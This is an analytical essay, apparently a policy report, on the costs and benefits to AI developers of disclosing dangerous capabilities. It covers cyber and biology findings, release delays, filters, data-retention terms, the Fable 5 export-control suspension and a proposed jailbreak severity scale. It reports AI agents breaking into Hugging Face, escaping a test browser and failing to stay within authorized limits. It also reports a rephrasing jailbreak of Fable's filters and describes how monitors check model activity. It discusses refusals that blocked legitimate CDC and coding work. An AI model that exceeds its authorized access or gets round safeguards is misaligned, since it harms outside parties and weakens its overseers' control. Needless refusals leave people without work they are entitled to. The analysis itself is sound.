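The evidence that the public warning brought in government customers is weak, because senior officials did not depend on the warning for information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies before it gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos. Officials who later asked for the model may have been responding to the briefing, to their own tests or to the announcement. The reported remarks by Hegseth and others concern what Anthropic's tools can do, and don't show that a published finding persuaded anyone.

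Agencies can also use the model without buying it. Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". This free work may lead to paid contracts later, as free credits may with Project Glasswing's corporate members. Those contracts might be classified, so the lack of a public one would be weak evidence that no contract exists.

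The announcement could still have influenced agencies indirectly. A front-page warning reaches more people than a private briefing to a few officials, including members of Congress, bank executives and allied governments, who may then press an agency to act. Public alarm about hacking would also have made it easier for the White House to explain meeting a company that the president had called "radical left" seven weeks earlier. These effects are plausible, but the model would have attracted some of the same attention if Anthropic had described only its skill.

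The dates of agencies' access requests would help separate the effect of private briefings from that of publicity. Suppose ten agencies had received private briefings and ten had not. If eight of the briefed agencies asked for access before April 7, and hardly any others asked until months later, the briefings would explain most of the demand. If all ten of the unbriefed agencies applied in the week after the announcement, publicity would be the better explanation. Even then, it would take an internal memo to show whether the danger impressed officials or they merely learned that the model existed.

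### Why biological danger is harder to sell

Governments can lawfully buy tools for some kinds of hacking, but they have promised not to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans its members from developing or keeping biological agents except in types and amounts justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union violated the convention with a large secret program, so the ban doesn't prove that nobody wants such weapons. But an American developer could not openly sell a model for that purpose, and a government buying one would want to hide the purchase.

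Lawful buyers want to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and treatments, and screen orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Some of the skills that make a model dangerous are also useful for this work, and a government that fears an attack may spend more on research and protection.

A published finding is nevertheless a poor advertisement for this work. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, while a government laboratory employs experts. A model that can raise a beginner to a basic level may not be able to teach a virologist anything. In cybersecurity, an agency can ask a model to find a flaw and check the result within days, but a new vaccine takes years of laboratory work and trials, and the model would be only one of many contributors to it. A warning might also prompt extra spending, but much of it would go to makers of vaccines,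 sensors and screening software, just as some of the demand for new encryption may go to security companies.

The safeguards that come with a biology finding can also hinder lawful users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The government still cited the refusals repeatedly in its case against the company.

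The appeals court in Washington also counted refusals of government requests against Anthropic, although the company had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The refused requests probably included those from the CDC, which, given the agency's work, likely concerned dangerous germs. If so, a safeguard against biological weapons first blocked the CDC, which had a legitimate need for the capability, and later helped the Pentagon justify excluding Anthropic.

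## What developers gave up after finding danger

When Claude refused the CDC's requests, Anthropic made a sacrifice that no court or regulator had required. Developers can make four sacrifices of this kind: losing sales by delaying or limiting a model, spending money and computing power on safeguards, turning away people with legitimate requests, and stopping research that would have led to the next model.

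A company has to weigh these costs against whatever it gains from a warning. Accepting them also gives outsiders some evidence that the warning was sincere, unless the company expected to recover the money through a better reputation.

| Case | What the developer gave up | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Sales | Nearly a year |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Computing power and some legitimate requests | From its release onward |
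| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Customers who would not let Anthropic store their data | Five and a half months, before Anthropic softened the terms |
| Astra, August 2026 | Some sales, then some legitimate cybersecurity work | A delay of up to four weeks, with limits that remained at launch |
| OpenAI's research, summer 2026 | Training runs and experiments | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |
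| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A release planned for October | No end date |

### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It did not offer the model to the public until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, analyzed the delay as a costly signal.

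CSET's report adds two kinds of costly signal to sunk costs and tied hands. The sender keeps paying an installment cost in the future, but pays a reducible cost at the start and can earn it back over time. CSET counted Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company could not recover the sales it missed. CSET argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released something similar, showed that it wanted to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a rival.

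It is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew that hundreds of millions of people wanted a chatbot, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little. In hindsight, it may have given up the chance to own the best-known chatbot, which would make this the largest loss in the table.

Anthropic was worried about speeding up a race between developers and had not found a dangerous skill in the first Claude. The case is therefore evidence that the company would accept a loss for the sake of caution, but it provides little evidence of what a developer loses by issuing a warning.

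### Filters on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards already in place, including filters that check conversations as they happen and block help with biological and similar weapons. The main drawbacks for Anthropic were the computing power these safeguards used and the requests they refused.

Anthropic's researchers had published figures for a prototype of such filters a few months earlier. With the prototype, the model used 23.7% more computing power than it did alone and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. Chips that could answer 1,000 requests without the filters could therefore answer about 810 with them. The prototype protected an earlier model, so the figures for Opus 4 may have been higher or lower.

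The extra refusals, about one in every 260 requests overall, don't fall evenly across users. If biologists sent 2% of all requests and received all the extra refusals, 19% of their requests would be affected and no one else would notice a change. A company could lose most of its customers in one profession this way without much change in its total sales.

### Fable's data-retention terms

Many banks and law firms will not let an AI company keep what they type. Anthropic had offered such customers "zero data retention", under which it stored neither their prompts nor Claude's answers. In June 2026 it announced that it would keep both for 30 days whenever a customer used Fable or Mythos, so that it could spot new kinds of cyberattack. It promised not to train its models on the data.

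Anthropic explained that the rule applied only to organizations with zero-retention agreements, because it already stored conversations from its consumer plans. These organizations were a fairly small group, but they were valuable customers. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company wrote in a report that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

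Competitors did not adopt Anthropic's data retention policy. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention terms in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was working on an alternative, which it began introducing on November 23. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data and alerts the company if it finds signs of an attack, but Anthropic cannot read the conversations. Metz reports that more than 100 customers helped develop the system.

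Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discussed Fable's retention problem in its prospectus, and lists it among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales. They were probably smaller than the number of annoyed customers suggests, because Anthropic did not apply the rule to the latest version of Opus. A law firm could stay with Opus, which cost about half as much as Fable, so Anthropic would have lost only part of the firm's spending.

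Anthropic predicted the damage in writing, so it can't have adopted the rule thinking that customers would like it. But it may have had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, since stored conversations could also help it catch rivals who copy Claude by collecting its answers.

### Astra's delay and its limits

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

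OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about four weeks later. It had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of those four weeks was delay. If ordinary work on the model would have taken three of those weeks anyway, the safety decision delayed the release by only one.

The limits on what Astra would do lasted longer. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity skills, and planned to extend access to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed riskier.

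OpenAI acknowledged that its checks could interrupt people who had done nothing wrong, including those doing defensive security work and those running long tasks or tasks with no obvious connection to security. A person using ChatGPT might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for a business that had built Astra into its own software, the task would stop. OpenAI said this would happen "occasionally" but did not give a rate, so a customer running thousands of tasks a day could not tell whether to expect it in one task in a hundred or one in a million.

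OpenAI probably gave up less by imposing the limits than it would have by delaying longer. Most customers don't want to break into browsers, and those who do could apply for access.

### Paused training and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped much of its research that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It first barred models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. In early September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

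OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without naming a sum. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive systems. If a serious alarm goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this use of computing power continues for as long as the company keeps monitoring.

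OpenAI made these sacrifices after both a breach and a finding, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presents both as reasons for the new rules. A company whose agents had just attacked another business would have had to secure its systems even if Astra had been only mediocre at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the strictest controls applied to Astra and other cyber-related work, so at least those controls were a response to the model's abilities.

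Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. It later disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This time OpenAI gave up a whole release, because of the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Some of the sales may only have been delayed until a later model. By late October, Mowshowitz was already writing about version 6.2 as the next one to watch.

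### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the sales a company loses through a delay:

Cost = expected monthly revenue × months of delay × share of sales lost for good

The last term is there because a customer who waits two months and then buys has only postponed a purchase. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $2 billion a month and delays it for two months. A quarter of that spending goes to rivals and never comes back, while the rest arrives late. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The delay costs:

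$2 billion × 2 × 0.25 = $1 billion

A critic or an admirer who counted every delayed sale as lost would put the cost at $4 billion, four times too high.

How much the delay cost the developer also depends on whether it had enough chips to serve the customers it kept waiting. The delay did not cost it any revenue that it lacked the chips to earn.

| Computing capacity | Sales the developer could have made each month | Share lost for good | Cost of a two-month delay |
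|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for everyone | $2 billion | 25% | $1 billion |
| Enough for 30% of demand, with room to catch up later | $0.6 billion | 25% | $0.3 billion |
| Enough for 30% of demand, with no room to catch up later | $0.6 billion | 100% | $1.2 billion |
| None to spare, because older models use all the chips | None | Not applicable | Almost nothing |

In the third row, the chips stand idle during the delay and are fully booked afterward. The developer can never make up the lost sales, because it cannot use August's computing time in October. In practice, it would probably use the chips for research or to run an older model, which would lower the cost.

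Anthropic was probably closer to the bottom row in spring 2026. Particle News reported that demand had strained Anthropic's chip supply, so withholding Mythos Preview from the public may have cost the company much less than the model's high price suggests.

But a chip shortage makes safeguards more expensive. Suppose a developer sells everything its chips can produce, for $2 billion a month, and then adds filters with the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's prototype. It can serve only about 81% as many requests, so it loses roughly $380 million a month. A company short of chips that wanted the cheapest way to look responsible would therefore delay a new model and skimp on filters.

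The share of sales lost for good is the hardest figure to estimate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model sells well for only six months, a two-month delay could take away a third of that time, unless its successor is late too. Prices also fall quickly, so a late model may earn less from each customer. But no developer has kept the lead for long, and customers who leave for a better model may come back for the next one.

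The formula leaves out stopped research. A pause in training may delay the next model and every later one, but none of those models has customers yet, and the company may make up some of the lost time.

### Did safety delay OpenAI's share offering?

If safety was the reason OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, that decision would be one of the largest sacrifices. On September 12, Altman told Ma (2026) that the company had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment, and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" for an offering (*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) noted that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the preceding days (*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

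Since June, OpenAI had been leaning toward a 2027 listing for financial reasons. Quartz (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that month that advisers had given Altman a choice between listing sooner at a lower price and waiting until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion. He would not accept less than $1 trillion, although OpenAI's latest private valuation was $730 billion. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) adds that the advisers were worried about volatile markets and SpaceX's poor share performance, and that OpenAI was making heavy losses while ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled.

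In August, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or earlier if business kept improving. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes her remarks alongside Altman's. His interview a few weeks later ruled out a 2026 listing that already seemed unlikely, so OpenAI gave up at most a small chance of going public in late 2026 for the sake of safety.

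Altman may still have been sincere. Tokenfeed, a minor news site, describes an earlier message in which he told staff that progress on self-improving AI might delay the offering, because there could be good reasons to be a private company while the world was changing so quickly. If the account is right, he had given this kind of reason before September. But the reason came up alongside the dispute over price, so the report that OpenAI delayed its offering on safety grounds is at best partly true.

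People also disagreed about whether delaying the IPO hurt OpenAI. Friar said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility. Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, thought OpenAI had more to lose from a delay than anyone else because it needed public investors to fund its losses.

### Restraint as publicity

Some critics think these sacrifices are advertising too. In Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a technology insider calls Anthropic's warnings a hype machine designed to help it corner the market. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position, and its limits on military use are part of that story. In comments published by her employer, the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says she thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety"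 to market itself and began to drop it when the company amended one of its main safety principles.

A delay of a few weeks is cheap enough that it could be explained as advertising. The hypothetical two-month delay cost $1 billion, less than 2% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by the end of July. A company would recover that money if looking responsible raised its sales by 2% for a year. It can also reduce the cost by timing the delay for when it is short of chips.

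Astra's delay best fits the objection that danger findings serve as advertising. OpenAI announced the delay at once, which told everyone that a formidable model was coming, and the model went on sale within a month. OpenAI's own policy required it to slow down, which is enough to explain the delay, but a company that wanted only publicity could have done much the same. The reserved cyber skills fit almost as well, since OpenAI gave up little by reserving them and Astra gained some of the same mystique as Mythos Preview. The listing can be explained without any sacrifice, because saying that the company is busy with safety sounds better than saying that investors won't pay its price.

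Developers give up even less when they issue general calls for caution. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that in the same two weeks in June, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released new flagship models, offered developers free tools and announced that they had filed to go public. Neither company gave up anything by publishing its warnings.

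Some other sacrifices were too little known for publicity to explain them. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, few people outside the company knew the model existed. CSET, a think tank, credited Anthropic for the delay the following year, but giving up sales in the hope of such praise would have been a very risky bet for a young company that needed money.

Anthropic's announcement of stricter safeguards for Opus 4 attracted attention, but the public would hardly have noticed whether the filters used 5% more computing power or 25%. Publicity can therefore explain the announcement much better than it can explain how much computing power Anthropic gave up. Similarly, OpenAI could have spent far less on monitoring its own experiments and still been praised for it, because outsiders cannot see how much it spends.

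Fable's retention terms are the hardest to explain as advertising. They did not make the model look much more powerful, and they annoyed the customers whose good opinion mattered most. Anthropic expected this and went ahead. In November, after a rival offered better terms, it retreated and looked for a less burdensome method, which shows roughly how much it was willing to bear.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was too expensive and too embarrassing to be good publicity. Each month without the model could lose OpenAI more sales, while the news made headlines for a few days, and customers learned from it that the model did not reliably follow instructions. Self-interest could still explain the decision. OpenAI had already been through one break-in, and a second one by a model on general sale could have hurt it far more than a missed release. Self-protection is also the most likely reason for much of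 the spending on OpenAI's research systems that summer.

Anthropic's prospectus is also some evidence against the objection, because the company did not present restraint purely as a selling point. In a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak, it warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

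The tone changed once the shares were sold. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. In CSET's terms, he was tying the company's hands. Eleven days later the company announced the delay in training its next model, and its shares rose by almost 16%, though partly for other reasons. A delay costs a company less than it appears to if the share price doesn't fall, and executives who watched the price that day may find the next delay easier to announce.

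Outsiders still have to take a developer's word that it paused work. A developer can move chips from one training run to another, and only its own records would show whether it had. Anthropic has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company. If they could read those records and publish their findings, they could report how long each pause lasted and whether the researchers had moved on to a different model.

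## Penalties and lost trust after danger became public

In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop letting foreigners use it. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone for about 18 days. The government decided the timing and the reasons, which a developer decides for itself when it delays its own model.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stricter filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

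On Thursday evening Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, called administration officials to report a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, without describing the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

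Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed on sale.

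In a June 18 letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published, members of Congress wrote that the Commerce Department's order appeared to be a significant new use of export law. They understood it to be an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

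It isn't clear that export control law applies. Fable stays where it is when someone in Paris types a question to it, and Lawfare doubts that this kind of remote use is an "export". The government's better argument is that the answers could be exports, because the rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled goods, such as tools for cyberattacks. But that argument supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters fail to block such answers. In the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Toner, who had praised the company's restraint in 2022, said export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept allied governments from using the models for defense.

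The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers got Fable to point out software flaws, reportedly just by rephrasing a question. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reviewed the findings and gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

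Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question any defender would ask. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. Anthropic also says government testers at CAISI examined the filters from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The administration described the dispute differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Sacks thought a way into a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness"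 and said the experience had damaged trust.

Both sides agree that the researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what the bypass exposed. Anthropic has the better evidence, because its comparison with other models is specific enough for others to repeat. The government still had some reason to worry, since a bypass that exposes a harmless skill may later lead to one that exposes a harmful skill, and officials had less than a day to decide.

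The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to another Axios article, which blamed a clash of personalities, but noted that many of its sources were anonymous. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, but Sacks denied any connection.

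### Whether Anthropic's warnings were used against it

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This explains why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could do everything described in Amazon's report. The government judged Fable by the reputation of its underlying model, and Anthropic had done more than anyone to establish that reputation in April.

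Sacks used the company's warnings more directly, writing that keeping Fable on sale was inconsistent with Anthropic's image as a safety-first laboratory and that the company had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A company's objections to strict treatment of a technology are weak if it has previously asked for such treatment.

Some technologists went further and blamed the ban on the warnings. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of what Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives had published that year. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The measure is crude because Anthropic spent much of the year in disputes with the government, and a statement objecting to a restriction would add to its count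 just as a warning would. The count also doesn't show which sentences officials read.

OpenAI's experience that month suggests that a company could face restrictions without saying much about danger. The White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). If Anthropic had kept quiet in April, officials would still have had private briefings and the British institute's test results, and might well have restricted Mythos-level models anyway.

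But OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order after its own. OpenAI's friendlier treatment may reflect better relations with officials, or lessons they learned from the Fable episode. The warnings probably made Anthropic an easier target and gave officials a ready justification, but they are much less likely to have caused the ban on their own.

One critic thought Anthropic wanted the fight. *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026), a newsletter article written while Fable was still offline, asks why a company known for safety didn't simply fix the problem. It answers that a quiet repair would have given Anthropic no "martyrdom to feed from", whereas a public clash let it remain the underdog. An official ban on national security grounds also makes a model look powerful.

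Anthropic did little to exploit that testimonial for Fable. It argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special and that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. If Anthropic had wanted people to fear Fable, it probably would not have worked so hard to show that Haiku could do the same. But when the ban ended, Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. The two claims are compatible because Fable's filters are supposed to account for the difference in risk. They also suit Anthropic's business well by making the restricted product sound powerful and the public one sound safe.

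### What the suspension cost Anthropic

No published figure isolates the lost sales. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings, points out that customers had used Fable for only three days, too short a time to depend on it. It also notes that two revenue figures more than two months apart can't be used to measure the effect of a suspension that, by its count, lasted 19 days.

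A rough limit on the loss is still possible. At the annual pace of $47 billion it reported in May, Anthropic would have taken in about $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable would have brought in a fifth of that, or $460 million, and all its users switched to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million. The one-fifth share is a guess, and some users may have left for a rival, but the immediate loss was almost certainly small for a company whose annual sales pace rose by $18 billion between May and the end of July.

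The new filter may have done more damage than the ban, because it stayed in place afterward. Anthropic's filters block requests that are clearly dangerous, requests that could serve either attack or defense, and, as a safety margin, some requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the filters will usually get through only requests in this margin. Anthropic had already made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and it classified Amazon's technique as falling within that margin.

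To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a filter that stops the technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the filter would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often, and pass that work to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz was scathing about this in *Fable #6*, where he summarized the supposed jailbreak as "fix this code" and said that debugging is fixing code. Anthropic therefore had to make its best model worse at something that programmers, who were among its most important customers, wanted it for.

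Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Some of it may have been useful, because officials who have already tested a model will find it harder to claim surprise after the launch.

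The ban also threatened the company's share sale. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the damage during the ban and again after it ended.

| FutureSearch's forecast | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely time of the share sale (median) | December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Latest plausible time | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Value 90 days after the sale, pessimistic case | About $627 billion | About $720 billion |
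| Value 90 days after the sale, median | Near $1.1 trillion | Near $1.1 trillion |

These are one forecaster's estimates. The ban hardly changed the outcome FutureSearch thought most likely, and mostly made the bad outcomes worse. Anthropic did sell its shares in November, and investors valued it well above $1.1 trillion even after the price fell in the first week. If the ban had a lasting effect on the company's value, other influences hid it.

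The risk of another order remained. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors similar restrictions could follow. A business that has rebuilt its software around Fable has to plan for suddenly losing access to the model. It might keep a second supplier ready, spending money there that would otherwise go to Anthropic.

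### Who else paid, and who gained

Amazon had good reason to want Fable to succeed. According to Fortune (2026), it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter came from that stake. This probably made Amazon's report more persuasive, because officials could see that Amazon would lose money if the report hurt Anthropic. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic in some ways, and its motives remain unclear. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security.

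OpenAI should have gained most from the suspension, since Fable's users needed another model, but the request to restrict GPT-5.6 reduced that advantage. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might also hesitate before its next launch, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars. Someone familiar with the episode told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime", in which no company would dare to defy the White House.

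The Mythos announcement also put pressure on other companies. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4* cites a New York Times report that the administration was pressing Meta, the last large developer holding out, to submit its models for supposedly voluntary review. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

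In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank comments that a lasting restriction would be bad for American technology companies generally, whose valuations are based on the assumption that AI will spread very quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both need customers worldwide to buy their best models, and foreign customers who can't count on access to an American model have a reason to choose one from another country.

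Chinese developers could benefit without issuing any warnings themselves. The security expert Alex Stamos, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable #6*, argued that American companies would now have to refuse many more defensive requests. Approved users can avoid those refusals, but a security company can't build a product for its own customers on a model that only approved users can use. Stamos expected such companies to turn to Chinese models. This is a prediction, but the policy does have a real weakness, because the restrictions push away the buyers who most want the dangerous skill. Those buyers are also the ones a warning about hacking is most likely to impress.

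| Who | Cost | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 18 days of Fable sales, stricter filters, promises to the government | Sympathy, and an official's statement that Mythos set the bar |
| OpenAI | A restricted launch of GPT-5.6 | Customers who could not use Fable |
| Amazon | Possible damage to its investment in Anthropic | Influence with officials |
| Security companies | More refusals during legitimate work | Safer software, if the filters stop attackers |
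| Chinese developers | None from the order itself | Foreign customers and security companies |

In the earlier invented example, one company's warning harmed all five developers equally, but in the Fable episode, the company that gave the warning suffered the heaviest and most visible harm. A developer that saw this might reasonably say less about its next model. It might also brief officials more fully in private, which would protect it from surprises without giving critics anything to quote.

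Anthropic responded by trying to get the industry to agree on how to rate the severity of jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's jailbreak would get a mixed score. It added almost nothing to existing tools, by Anthropic's account, but anyone could think of asking a model to fix some code, and doing so takes no skill. Even with an agreed scale, officials and the company could have argued about which criterion mattered most. How much a jailbreak adds to existing tools seems the right place to start, since an easy way to get something already freely available does little harm. The scale would also make it harder for officials to act on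 a model's reputation alone, because they would have to compare the jailbreak with what other models can do.

### When the model acts without permission

In the Fable case, people persuaded a model to do something its maker had tried to block. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was worse, because it required no jailbreak and harmed a company outside the test.

A break-in of this kind is in one respect better evidence of skill than a company's own test result. A developer can choose an easy target for its test or leave out the failures, but an outside victim has its own records of the break-in and no reason to exaggerate the attacker's skill.

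A buyer also bears the risk of the developer's lack of control. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser during a test, it did what its testers wanted. Customers could infer that the model was skilled and that OpenAI had looked for the skill before selling it. The Hugging Face case showed them just as much about the model's skill, but it also made them wonder what an agent might do with access to their own networks.

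Suppose that a bank's security team hears about a contained test and decides that the model is worth $1 million a year more than it had thought. An insurer, which has little use for hacking, raises its estimate by only $0.1 million. If they hear about a break-in instead, they raise their estimates of the model's skill by the same amounts, but they also raise the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 4% a year. An accident would cost either of them $50 million, so the expected loss rises by $1.5 million. Monitoring that costs $0.4 million a year would prevent four fifths of this additional loss. (All these figures are invented.)

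| Change in the model's yearly value to the buyer | Bank's security team | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| After a contained test | +$1.0 million | +$0.1 million |
| After a break-in, without monitoring | −$0.5 million | −$1.4 million |
| After a break-in, with monitoring | +$0.3 million | −$0.6 million |

The break-in makes the model more attractive to a buyer that wants the dangerous skill and can control it cheaply, and less attractive to everyone else. Control may not be cheap, because a customer would have to pay for something like OpenAI's monitoring of its own research, either directly or through higher prices.

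The unauthorized access to Mythos in April was even worse publicity, because customers learned nothing new from it about what the model could do. According to Tom's Hardware, the outsiders had used information from a data breach. The episode gave officials reason to doubt the company's assurances when Amazon called two months later.

How far the damage spreads depends on what people think went wrong. If they blame one company's careless test setup, its rivals can win customers by advertising their own precautions. If they conclude that any sufficiently capable agent might do the same, every developer loses trust. Both explanations are often partly true. The OpenAI model that reached the live internet in September exploited a configuration mistake that another company might not have made. But a weaker model might not have found it, and all the leading developers are trying to build stronger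 models.

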